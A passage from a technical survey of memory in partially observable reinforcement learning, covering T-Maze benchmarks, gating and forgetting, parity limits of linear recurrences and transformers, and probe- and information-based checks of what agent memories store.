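Learning over a long gap would be harder, because dropping the sign doesn't affect the reward until the junction, which turns the memory problem into a credit assignment problem. If an agent with two slots drops an observation at random at each choice, the sign survives the 15 choices in the short maze about once in 33,000 episodes. If the agent keeps the sign 80% of the time at each choice, it survives about once in 28 episodes, so a small shift toward keeping it can get learning started. In a maze of 1,000 steps, however, even an agent that keeps the sign 99.9% of the time at each step will lose it in most episodes.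 Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of slots, agents spent more steps without the sign in memory as the training mazes got longer.

Adaptive stacking can provably find an optimal policy if the agent learns from complete, unbiased returns. For value learning, the proof needs the further assumption that all histories that leave the same observations in memory have the same value. Discounting breaks this assumption even in the paper's T-Maze example. With three corridor cells and two memory slots, the memory is the same in every cell, but the values are $\gamma^3$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma$. This does no harm there because the best action is also the same in all three cells. The method also worked on a robot reaching task that violates the assumption, where the goal changes every 50 steps and is visible only briefly. An agent with four slots did better than one that saw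 the last 50 observations.

Adaptive stacking suits tasks where a few observations contain everything the agent needs. If the agent has to average 100 noisy readings or count events, no small set of stored observations is enough.

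## Memory that must be updated along the way

In the ordinary T-Maze, an agent stores one bit and then only has to keep it unchanged. In many other tasks, the agent has to replace or transform what it stored, because a later sign may cancel the first one or the latent state may change with every action, as a robot's heading does when the robot turns. A memory that retains everything can make this harder.

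### Forgetting at the right moment

Suppose that several corridors follow one another, each with its own sign, and that only the latest sign matters at each junction. Let $c_t$ be +1 or −1 when a sign is visible and 0 otherwise. A single linear unit computes

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + c_t.$$

If every corridor takes $l$ steps, the latest cue contributes $\lambda^l$ to the state at the junction, the cue before it $\lambda^{2l}$, and so on. With ten-step corridors and $\lambda = 0.99$, the last three cues contribute 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, so two old north signs outweigh a new south sign. With $\lambda = 0.9$ they contribute 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04, and the latest cue always outweighs all the earlier ones together. This holds whenever $\lambda^l < 1/2$, which for ten steps means $\lambda$ below 0.93.

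A fixed factor can therefore work if all corridors have the same length. But if the lengths vary between 2 and 100 steps, the factor must be below 0.71 for the latest cue to outweigh the earlier ones after a run of two-step corridors. In a 100-step corridor, a factor that small shrinks the cue to about $10^{-15}$ of its size before the agent can use it.

An update gate like a GRU's removes the conflict. If the gate opens at every sign and stays almost shut in between, each new cue replaces the old one and remains in memory for as long as necessary. The gate only has to depend on the current observation, because the sign shows when to rewrite the memory.

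Steady forgetting suits tasks where the goal sometimes switches sides without notice and every step brings fresh but noisy evidence about where it is. For cases like this, Zhao and colleagues study a linear memory that, at each step, multiplies the old evidence by $1-\delta$ and adds the new evidence with weight $\delta$. If the latent state departs from its usual deterministic course with a small probability of order $\varepsilon$ per step, the memory's error rate is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as for the best nonlinear method. In a chain of corridors, however, each cue appears only once, so steady forgetting loses information that the agent can't get back.

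### The Endless T-Maze

In January 2026, Shchendrigin and colleagues turned the chain of corridors into a test, the Endless T-Maze. Each corridor begins with a left or right cue that is visible for one step. After that, the agent sees only what fraction of the corridor it has covered. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn −1. The agent succeeds if it gets through all the corridors in the episode, so an agent that guesses at every junction finishes three corridors 12.5% of the time and ten almost never. The corridors are either all the same length or random lengths up to a maximum.

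They compared an LSTM, the transformer GTrXL, a memoryless feedforward network and two networks with structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps a set of traces that decay exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores a matrix and learns which of its entries to strengthen or weaken at each step. The table gives average success rates for some of the settings:

| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
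|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Always 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

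FFM's results fit the arithmetic of the single unit quite well. It can rewrite its memory when the corridor lengths are fixed, and it can handle random lengths when there is nothing to rewrite, but it fails when a task requires both. However, forgetting can't fully explain its score of 0.00 on three random corridors, which is worse than guessing. These agents must also have failed to reach the junctions or to turn there.

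The averages are less reliable than they look. As with GTrXL on a single short corridor, some of them probably come from fewer than the ten runs described. Two perfect runs and one near-total failure would give exactly the LSTM's average of 0.69 and standard error of 0.31. Low scores are also hard to compare. The memoryless agent got through three five-cell corridors almost twice as often as it should have by guessing, and the journal version of the paper ranks GTrXL above SHM, while the January version ranks SHM higher.

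The training setup also favoured the LSTM. All agents trained on two million steps of experience, but the LSTM learned from batches of 2,048 steps, while FFM, SHM and the feedforward network used batches of 65,536. The listed settings imply about 39,000 weight updates for the LSTM and 1,500 for the others. The LSTM's learning rate started six times as high as theirs.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its learned forget gate. To test this, they compared the LSTM with a GRU and a plain recurrent network on fixed-length corridors, training all three with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU could handle more or fewer corridors than in training and, to a limited extent, corridors of a different length. The LSTM handled changes of length best. This is better evidence that gates help than the main comparison,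 though it doesn't rule out that a network without gates could learn to rewrite its memory.

Their second test, Color-Cubes, takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with three coloured cubes. In each of three phases, the agent is given a target colour and has to walk to the cube of that colour. It sees the cubes' colours and positions when the phase starts and again whenever a cube teleports, which happens with a probability of 0.3 per step. On the hardest level, the updates after a teleport leave out the colours.

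All five agents scored zero on the two harder levels. On the easiest level, with a single cube and nothing to rewrite, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time and the other three agents with memory always succeeded. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that a memory that can only forget is not enough for the harder levels. But by their description, the target cube never teleports during its own phase, so on the middle level an agent could note where the target is at the start and ignore every teleport. None of the agents saw the whole grid at every step, so we can't tell whether they failed at remembering or at something else, such as finding the reward.

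### Rewriting without erasing

In October 2026, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues tested three more agents on the Endless T-Maze in *ALER*. Their own agent, also called ALER, adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. At each step it writes to the slots with weights that tend to concentrate on a single slot, so one write can replace what that slot held. The second agent, S5, is a stack of linear recurrences whose retention factors don't depend on the input. The third, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), is a 2016 design that reads from and writes to an external memory. ALER and S5 scored 1.00 in all eight settings with random corridor lengths. The DNC solved single corridors of fixed length but scored at most 0.02 in every other setting.

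The S5 result weakens the case that rewriting memory requires a learned forget gate. A single fixed decay factor can't handle corridors of random length, but S5 had two layers and a state of 256 numbers. A nonlinear readout can compare many traces with different decay rates to determine which cue came last, at least in corridors of no more than ten cells. The comparison with the January agents is uneven because S5 and ALER trained for six million steps, while the results for those agents come from two million.

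ALER also generalized better to longer corridors than the LSTM. After training on ten corridors of length 10, it still succeeded every time at length 30, where the LSTM always failed.

To see what ALER had stored, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read the cue from different parts of the network. In corridors of length 50, the first sight of a new cue raised the classifier's accuracy on the slots from 0.52, about chance, to 0.99, so a single write was enough to store the cue. ALER learned to act on the current cue at the junction, but it hadn't erased the previous corridor's cue, which a classifier could still read there from the LSTM's state with an accuracy of 0.98. To rule out that the classifier was inferring the previous cue from the current one, the researchers repeated the test with the current cue held fixed. Accuracy was 0.99, compared with 0.48 for shuffled labels.

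The slots' contribution is less clear. When the researchers cut off the policy's access to them, success on 20 corridors of length 50 fell from 0.72 to 0.48, but with only three runs, the 0.48 has a standard error of 0.29.

Erasing the old cue can be a mistake. In another of their mazes, some floor tiles, called runes, change the meaning of the cue. An Invert rune reverses it, and a ResetRules rune restores the original meaning. If the maze has only Invert runes, the agent needs to remember only the current answer, which takes one bit. If a reset may follow, the agent must also remember the first cue, for a total of two bits.

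### Parity, and why some linear memories can't track it

An Invert rune flips the agent's stored answer from left to right or from right to left, so the new answer depends on the old one. If a corridor can contain any number of these runes, the agent has to know whether it has crossed an odd or an even number of them, which is the parity problem.

One unit is enough to solve it. Store the cue as +1 or −1 and let

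$$h_t = a_t\, h_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = -1 \text{ at a rune}, \quad a_t = +1 \text{ elsewhere}.$$

Two kinds of linear recurrence can't compute whether the number of runes is odd or even for sequences of every length. In the first, which includes S5, the factor that multiplies the state is the same at every step, so a rune adds a fixed amount to the state whatever the state contains. The network can therefore count runes, but the readout has to turn the count into "odd" or "even". This is easy for three runes, but for a thousand the readout has to change its answer a thousand times as the count rises.

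The second kind includes Mamba, a popular recurrence whose factors depend on the input but always lie between 0 and 1. Such a factor can shrink the state or keep it, but can't change its sign. Grazzi, Siems and Zela (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that no linear recurrence with only positive eigenvalues (the factors, if the recurrence is diagonal) can solve parity at finite precision. When they allowed factors down to −1, Mamba learned parity. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that a single layer needs both negative factors and dependence on the input, and that putting them in separate layers doesn't help.

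Other updates need more than a change of sign. To count modulo 3, the state has to return to its starting point after three steps, which a rotation by 120 degrees can do but a real factor can't. Keeping track of three cups while someone swaps them is harder still, because the order of the swaps matters. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so a single diagonal layer can't represent this. But a swap is easy to write as a full matrix:

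$$I - 2kk^\top \;\text{ with }\; k = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, -1)^\top \quad\text{maps}\quad (x, y)^\top \;\text{to}\; (y, x)^\top.$$

DeltaNet, another linear recurrence, multiplies its state by matrices of this form, with a $k$ that depends on the input. Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of such matrices, with eigenvalues from −1 to 1, can track any system with finitely many states. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM among the designs that escape the limit, while Mamba and the older S4 don't. All recurrent networks, including these, have a fixed-size state, so they do worse than transformers when a task requires looking up many separate items.

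### The case against transformers

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that transformers are a poor choice for partially observable tasks in general. Their argument starts from regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Every regular language can be turned into a POMDP in which the agent observes one symbol per step and earns a reward at the end if it correctly judges whether the string belongs to the language. An agent that can solve all POMDPs must therefore be able to recognise all regular languages.

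Their first theorem concerns the hardest regular languages, such as tracking the order of five objects as they are shuffled. A transformer processes all steps in parallel, in a number of rounds set by its depth. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a transformer of any fixed depth fails on these languages at some sequence length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length and its numerical precision grows logarithmically.

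The second theorem covers parity. If one of $n$ inputs changes, the output of a transformer with softmax attention changes by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. But changing one bit always changes the parity. If the readout has a bounded slope, the action values for "odd" and "even" get closer as $n$ grows, and at some length the agent can no longer tell them apart.

A T-Maze of unlimited length also meets the theorem's conditions, since changing the sign changes the correct turn, yet transformers have solved mazes of 1,500 steps. They can because the constant in front of $1/n$ depends on the weights. To give the sign 90% of the attention, its matching score has to exceed the others by 9.5 at 1,500 steps and by 16 at a million, which is not a large increase. This doesn't work for parity, because every bit matters equally and the network can't concentrate on one of them. Lu and colleagues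 note one exception, a transformer constructed by another group that recognises parity if one looks only at which output is largest and not at how large it is. An agent that picks the action with the highest value uses its outputs in this way.

The other main reply is that depth helps a great deal. To find the parity of 1,024 bits, a network can combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, finishing in ten rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that a transformer can imitate $T$ steps of any finite-state machine with depth proportional to $\log T$, and some machines with constant depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for any regular language up to length $n$. This is 45 layers for 1,024 symbols, and each doubling of the length adds four. Fewer layers might also work, but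 according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), experiments suggest that depth may have to grow with $\log n$ for training to succeed on some machines.

Lu and colleagues also trained agents on three tasks built from regular languages. All the networks handled short strings, but as the strings got longer, an LSTM did best, followed by a linear recurrent unit (LRU) and then a GPT-style transformer. On the parity task with strings of length 25, the LSTM's and the LRU's states formed separate groups for odd and even parity. The transformer's states reflected little more than the current symbol, and it seemed to compute the answer only at the end.

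Lu and colleagues found the same weakness on simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, where the transformer averaged 39, the LRU 88 and the LSTM 75. But a few recent steps are enough to estimate the hidden values in those tasks, so limits on very long sequences can't explain the difference. The LRU, which they recommend, uses the same factors at every step and therefore can't track parity at arbitrary length either. They acknowledge that it has no guarantee for regular languages.

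### When the limits matter

These theorems concern arbitrary lengths, while every experiment has a finite one. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, measured how far different networks get in practice. They trained the networks with direct supervision on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest tested length at which accuracy was still at least 90%, for the better of one and two layers:

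| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | failed |
| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Linear with input-dependent gate | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Plain recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nonlinear with state-dependent gate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Mamba learned parity up to the training length although no Mamba can compute it in general. Gated DeltaNet, which has much greater theoretical power, lost track of three objects somewhere between 200 and 300 steps. Chung and colleagues explain this by the way errors build up. Take a series of inputs that leaves the true state unchanged, such as two inversions. Over that series, a linear memory maps $h$ to $Ah + b$. If it represents two different states exactly, by vectors $c$ and $c'$, then

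$$Ac + b = c, \quad Ac' + b = c' \quad\Rightarrow\quad A(c - c') = c - c'.$$

The memory therefore can't shrink an error that points from one state towards the other. If the two states lie at +1 and −1 and each step adds an error of 0.001 towards the other state, the memory reaches the midpoint after 1,000 steps. Small errors don't add up in a nonlinear unit such as $\tanh(2h)$, because it returns to its resting point. But the same shrinking of small changes makes its gradient vanish, so the networks that track a state most accurately can also be the hardest to train to remember.

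In reinforcement learning tasks with only a few updates, how well a network trains seems to matter more than these limits. The corridors with runes have ten cells and at most three Invert runes. With three Invert runes and a ResetRules rune, GTrXL and S5 succeeded in 99% of episodes and the LSTM in 81%, the reverse of what the theory would suggest for long sequences. Lu and colleagues note that most pure memory tasks only require the agent to pick out a few past observations, and they knew of no benchmark with discrete states in their hardest class. The limits are likely to matter when many events, far more than in training, change the latent state and no later observation reveals it again.

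### An agent that doesn't know which way it turned

The agent's own actions are often what changes the latent state. A robot that turns clockwise goes from facing north to facing east, or from east to south. To keep track of its heading, it has to know both its old heading and what it just did. Zhao and colleagues show that if each action $a$ rearranges the latent states in a fixed way, described by a permutation matrix $P(a)$, a linear memory can still follow the belief exactly. It stores the logarithm of the belief, up to a constant, and updates it by

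$$w_t = P(a_{t-1})\, w_{t-1} + \log p(o_t \mid \cdot),$$

where the last term is a vector with one entry per state. The matrix has to change with the action, which isn't possible if the network never receives the action as an input.

*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* tested three ways to handle this: leaving the action out, adding it as a further input, or using a separate weight matrix for each action:

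$$h_t = \tanh(W[o_t, h_{t-1}] + v_{a_{t-1}}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_t = \tanh(W_{a_{t-1}}[o_t, h_{t-1}] + b).$$

In the additive version, an action shifts the input to the tanh by the same vector whatever the current heading, so the network has to learn the rotation indirectly. The multiplicative version can learn one rotation per action. The researchers gave all versions about the same number of weights, so the multiplicative GRU had 10 units and the additive one had 17.

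In Bakker's T-Maze with a corridor of length 10, the choice hardly mattered, and a GRU without action input was the most consistent. The sign there means the same thing whatever the agent does afterwards. In the Directional T-Maze, the agent can only move forward or turn on the spot, and what it sees depends on which way it faces. At the start, the wall on the goal's side looks different from the others, so the agent has to know its heading to tell which side that is. Its observations don't show the heading, and because it acts at random 10% of the time, it can't infer its last turn from the action it chose.

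Across 100 runs of 300,000 steps each, neither the plain network nor the GRU learned this maze without action inputs. The additive versions didn't learn it in that time either, and the multiplicative versions did best. The pattern was similar in a shorter maze where the agent saw images of even or odd handwritten digits instead of a simple code. There the additive GRU failed and the multiplicative GRU did quite well, though not as well as with the simple code.

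The drawback of the multiplicative version is its size. With 18 possible actions, as in Atari games, and 1,024 inputs and units, it needs 38 million recurrent weights, compared with about 2 million for the additive version. The researchers tried to shrink it by building its matrices from a limited number of shared factors. Performance generally improved as they added factors, but it dropped sharply when there were too many.

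## Checking whether the learned memory matches the requirement

Suppose that an agent turns the correct way in every episode of a T-Maze. The task requires it to remember one bit, but a perfect score doesn't show that its memory state holds that bit. There are three things to check, in this order:

1. Is the memory state sufficient? Together with the current observation, it has to keep every distinction that the required behaviour depends on.
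2. How much surplus does it hold, beyond what the behaviour requires?
3. Does the agent use it when it acts?

The check for sufficiency comes before the check for size because a memory of the right size can hold the wrong information. A one-bit memory is the right size for the T-Maze, but the bit might record the texture of a wall instead of the sign.

We can't answer any of these questions from the reward. An agent can score perfectly without holding the cue in its memory state if the cue leaked into a later observation or the agent stored it in its own position. An agent that remembers the sign and fifty irrelevant facts turns the correct way just as often as one that remembers only the sign. A low reward is also hard to interpret. The robot arms that had to remember an object's mass often failed because they measured it badly, even when their memory could hold the measurement.

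In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated agent that looks for food and water in a large arena and sees only a small part of it at a time. When they removed about 90% of the network's weights during training, the agent performed about as well as before, but in some cases its location became easier to decode from its memory state. The reward curves didn't show this change.

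### What a probe can show

The usual way to look for a cue in a memory state is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the cue from the state, and test it on new episodes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a linear probe to predict where their agent had been a given number of steps earlier, or would be that many steps later. They fitted the probe on the first three quarters of each episode, tested it on the last quarter, and compared its error with that of always predicting the average displacement.

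If a probe does no better than chance, the memory state may lack the cue or may hold it in a form that the probe can't use. If the probe succeeds, the cue is present, but the agent may not have learned to store it, since frozen GRUs with random weights can preserve a cue for 128 steps. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the current observation alone therefore gives useful baselines.

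A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the cue. In the two-weight model of storing and reading, a network with a storage weight of 1 and a readout weight of 0 holds the sign perfectly but still guesses at the junction. In one of the agents that Li and colleagues trained on images, the arm's position while carrying the object differed by 5.7 cm depending on the object's correct slot. An observer could have identified the slot from the arm, but the agent chose between the slots no better than chance. A network can also hold a cue it doesn't need, as ALER's did when it kept the previous corridor's cue although only the current one mattered.

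### Comparing the memory state with the belief

Instead of decoding one variable, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared the memory state with the whole belief. They trained five kinds of recurrent network with a recurrent version of Q-learning. They knew the transition and observation probabilities of each task, so they could compute the belief for every history. (For a hiking task with continuous positions, they approximated it with a set of sampled states.)

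They then estimated the mutual information between the memory state $h$ and the belief $b$, which is the number of bits that either one provides about the other. Computing this exactly requires the joint distribution of $h$ and $b$, so they used a lower bound that a neural network $T$ can learn from samples:

$$I(h;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\,[T(h,b)] \;-\; \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right].$$

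Here $p$ is the distribution of real pairs, in which the memory state and the belief come from the same history, and $q$ is the distribution of mismatched pairs, made by shuffling the beliefs. Training raises $T$ on real pairs and lowers it on mismatched ones. If the memory state contained no information about the belief, $T$ couldn't separate the two kinds of pair and the bound would stay at zero.

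In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the estimate and the return rose together during training, with a linear correlation of 0.82. With a corridor of length 100, the correlation was 0.53. The LSTM struggled to reach a high return in both mazes, and its memory held less information about the belief than the memories of the networks that did well. No network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the best possible return in either maze.

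These numbers are much larger than the one bit that the sign requires, because the belief also covers the agent's position. An agent that walks straight through the shorter maze passes through 51 positions, each with two possible signs, so identifying the state takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits, of which 5.67 are about position. The best networks came close to this total, with estimates of about 6.5 bits. But a network that counted its steps and forgot the sign could exceed 5 bits and still have to guess which way to turn at the junction. A network that held only the sign and the current observation could turn correctly every time with about 1.3 bits.

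So a policy doesn't need 5 bits to solve the maze, and the figure probably reflects what the network needs to learn the value function in Q-learning. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value of walking east increases as the junction gets closer, so the network has to know its position to predict that value. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does.

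Mutual information may also rise with return partly because the agent visits more states. An agent that hardly leaves the first few cells has a belief that varies little, so its memory state can share little information with that belief. As the agent learns to move beyond those cells, the mutual information can rise even if its memory doesn't improve. This can't fully explain the link, because Lambrechts and colleagues found that the mutual information also rose when they measured it on histories from a completely random policy, which doesn't change during training.

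They also tested whether the networks learn to ignore irrelevant information, by giving the agent noisy measurements of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task. As a GRU trained on reward learned the 50-cell maze, its memory state held more and more information about the maze and less and less about the drifting variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. But with four drifting variables, the memory state still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

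### Belief or value gradient

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, May 2026) argues that in continuous control, a memory state only needs to hold the gradient of the value function, rather than the belief.

Their agent applies a control $u$ to a system whose state $x$ changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. It pays a cost for the states it visits and a cost $c(u)$ for the control. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest future cost from state $x$, and let $\lambda = \nabla_x V(x)$. Each entry of $\lambda$ gives the change in future cost per unit of a small change in one part of the state. The best control minimises

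$$c(u) + u^\top g(x)^\top \lambda.$$

The second term is the rate at which the control changes the future cost through its effect on the state. If $c(u) = \tfrac12 u^\top R u$, setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \lambda$. An agent that knows $\lambda$ and the effect of its controls, $g(x)$, can therefore act optimally without any other information about the state. Control theorists call $\lambda$ the co-state.

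How much the agent can leave out of memory depends on the problem. In a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the memory state can hold $P\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the agent's best estimate of the state and $P$ is a fixed matrix. The derivation assumes that $P$ is invertible, so $P\hat x$ determines $\hat x$, and the agent drops only its uncertainty about the estimate. Leeftink and colleagues describe the two accounts as "nested rather than opposed" because the belief contains everything the memory may use, and the co-state is the part needed to choose the action.

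To find out whether networks learn this by themselves, they trained agents to bring an oscillating system with two variables to rest. The agents observed only one of the variables. The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically and fitted a linear probe that predicts the optimal co-state from the agent's memory state. A memory state that tracks the true state perfectly would already do fairly well at this, because a linear function of the true state explains 87% of the variance in the co-state. They therefore used this share as a ceiling for pure state tracking, recalculated it for the states that each agent visited, and looked for memory states that exceeded it:

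| Network | Reward only: variance explained | Difference from ceiling | With co-state training: variance explained | Difference from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

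The minGRU and minLSTM are simplified networks whose gates depend only on the current input, and S6 is the recurrence used in Mamba. When trained on reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. The extra training on the right of the table trains the memory state so that a linear transformation of it matches the gradient, with respect to the current observation, of the return predicted by the critic, the part of the agent that predicts returns. This put every network except the LRU clearly above the ceiling. It also increased the returns of simulated humanoid robots, though only slightly for S6.

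The higher returns don't prove that the co-state is the right target. The extra training also made the true state easier to decode in every network except the LRU, so the agents may have improved because they estimated the state better. The probe shows only what information the memory contains, not whether the agent uses it. The theory also assumes continuous states and a differentiable value function, so it doesn't carry over directly to the T-Maze, where the goal is on one of two sides and the agent moves a whole cell at a time.

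### Counting the bits

Li and colleagues compare how much information a trained agent stores with the minimum it would need just to reproduce an expert's behaviour. This is difficult with an ordinary network because a single real number can in principle store any amount of information. Their own agents use discrete codes, so the researchers can count how often each code occurs and calculate the entropy.

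With $\Gamma_t$ again the class of compatible histories at step $t$, the score for sufficiency is

$$S_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{H}[\Gamma_t \mid h_t, o_t]}{\mathbb{H}[\Gamma_t \mid o_t]}.$$

The score equals 1 if the memory state and the observation always determine the class, and 0 if the memory state adds nothing to the observation. The threshold of 0.9 for a sufficient run is strict. A one-bit memory that is wrong in 4% of episodes leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty and scores only 0.76. However, the exact threshold rarely mattered. In one set of 160 runs, every sufficient run scored 1.000 throughout the wait before placement, and no other run scored above 0.37.

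If a run is sufficient, the surplus is the entropy of the code minus the requirement, $\mathbb{H}[h_t \mid o_t] - \mathbb{H}[\Gamma_t \mid o_t]$.

In sufficient runs, the number of values that the hidden variable could take had almost no effect on how much the agents stored. In the task with hidden masses, the requirement during the grasp is zero, and the agents stored between 0.00 and 0.10 bits as the number of masses grew from 4 to 512. Training included a small penalty for storage, but agents trained without it still stored only 0.10 bits with 512 masses. In another task, a display shows one of up to 512 values. The expert grasps according to which quarter of the range the value lies in and places the object according to which half. This requires two bits, which is about what the agents stored in sufficient runs with 32, 128 or 512 values.

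The researchers also trained agents to identify the hidden mass, and gave them more codes to make this possible. These agents stored 2.25 bits with 4 masses and 8.71 bits with 512. Even when the training data covered all 512 masses, they completed the task in only 23% of episodes, compared with 99% for agents trained only to imitate. This was partly because both objectives shared one small memory. When the researchers gave identification a separate memory, success rose to at least 90%.

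All of these agents learned by imitating an expert. The results show that a network can learn to store little more than it needs, but agents that learn from reward may store more unnecessary information. The Q-learning agents of Lambrechts and colleagues did, though they also had to predict values.

Li and colleagues also applied the protocol to two tasks they hadn't designed, the memory chain and the Passive T-Maze. Of 192 runs, 87 were sufficient, and all 87 stored exactly the required amount halfway through the delay. This agreement is expected, because only the cue differs between episodes up to that point. A deterministic memory can therefore hold at most the cue's information, and a sufficient one must hold at least that much. These tasks mainly test whether agents acquire the memory at all, and none of the 32 runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps acquired it.

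### Surplus that stays after use

In the memory chain, agents need only one bit once they see the question, which specifies the bit to report. At that point, sufficient runs that had stored two bits still held 1.91 bits on average, and those that had stored three held 2.69. The question appears at the final step, so the storage penalty could encourage forgetting only at that step.

In the grasp-and-place task, agents have much longer to forget the grasp side. In sufficient runs that trained to the end with the extra signal about the expert's future behaviour, agents held about 2.1 bits while waiting to place the object, though they needed only one. The grasp side accounted for at most 0.02 bits of the surplus, while the arm's initial horizontal position, which varied slightly between episodes, accounted for about half. Knowing this position presumably helps agents predict the expert's exact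 movements, which the extra signal rewards.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Li and colleagues removed the variation in the starting position and retrained the agents, the surplus fell from 1.16 bits to 0.23. When they kept the variation but faded out the extra signal before the end of training, the surplus fell to about 0.2 bits. The signal helped the agents acquire the memory, and once it was gone, the storage penalty could remove most of what they didn't need. In agents that see images, fading out the signal also reduced the surplus, from 2.01 bits to 1.13.

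### Measuring the wrong part of the agent

A bit count is only meaningful if it covers everything the agent carries forward. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by letting a GRU keep its ordinary continuous state and measuring only a discrete code computed from that state. On the grasp-and-place task, the agent needed a theoretical minimum of two bits, but the code held only 1.06 because the GRU state carried the rest.

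The same mistake is easy to make with other networks. An LSTM passes on a cell state as well as its output, so a probe or bit count that covers only the output can miss the cue. In a transformer, everything in the context window counts as memory. A GRU can also recover information late. Six runs with the extra GRU state passed when the researchers checked sufficiency only in the wait before placement, but only one passed when they also checked the wait before the grasp and the grasp itself.

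Information can also reach the agent from outside its network. Li and colleagues found three such leaks in early versions of their tasks. In one, the camera took its picture a step late. In another, tiny differences in how the gripper touched the object revealed its mass. In the weighing task, the arm put heavy objects down up to 11 mm further forward, so an object's position revealed its mass. A classifier predicted the mass class from observations during the gap with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

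They then created a leak on purpose to see which checks would detect it. During the wait before placement, they shifted the object's apparent height up or down by a few millimetres depending on the correct slot. An 8 mm shift raised success from 59% to 96% and reduced errors in the arm's movements, so the result on the contaminated task looked better by the usual measures.

The researchers had planned to flag any agent that placed the object correctly while storing less than 0.9 bits. This flagged only one of 96 runs, because agents that relied on the leak filled their memory with other things. After seeing the data, they instead flagged agents that placed the object correctly although their memory was insufficient during that wait. This caught 11 of 15 correct agents at a shift of 2 mm and 8 of 14 at 4 mm, with no false alarms among 166 correct agents trained on clean data without extra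 signals. At 8 mm it caught only 4 of 16, because the leak was so clear that many agents copied it into memory. Testing the observations directly with a classifier is therefore safer.

### What the actions reveal

One can also estimate how much memory an agent uses without looking inside it. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, did this by measuring how much the earlier history tells an observer about the agent's action, beyond what the current observation already tells. If $Z_{1:t-1}$ stands for all earlier observations, actions and rewards, this is

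$$I(a_t; Z_{1:t-1} \mid o_t) \;\le\; \log_2 K,$$

where $K$ is the number of different memory states that the agent needs. The inequality holds because the earlier history can influence the action only through the memory state, and a memory with $K$ states can't pass on more than $\log_2 K$ bits.

At the junction of a T-Maze, an agent scores 1 bit if it always turns correctly, 0.53 bits if it is right 90% of the time, and 0 if it guesses. Unlike a probe, this method detects only memory that affects behaviour. It can also be applied to animals or people.

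However, it misses information that the agent is holding for later. In a T-Maze, the estimate is zero at every step until the junction. The theorem lets one restrict the measurement to situations where memory should matter, which solves this problem if one knows which situations those are.

Dann and colleagues applied the method to agents playing 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded games for each. The agents could see the last four frames, so the researchers knew how much memory was available and could measure how much of it each agent used. The amount differed sharply between games. Estimating information from samples is difficult with so many possible screens, because if almost every history occurs only once, even random actions appear to depend on the history. The researchers therefore repeated each calculation 100 times with randomly drawn actions, and counted a result as significant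 only if it reached the 95th percentile of those values.

### Clearing, freezing and swapping the memory state

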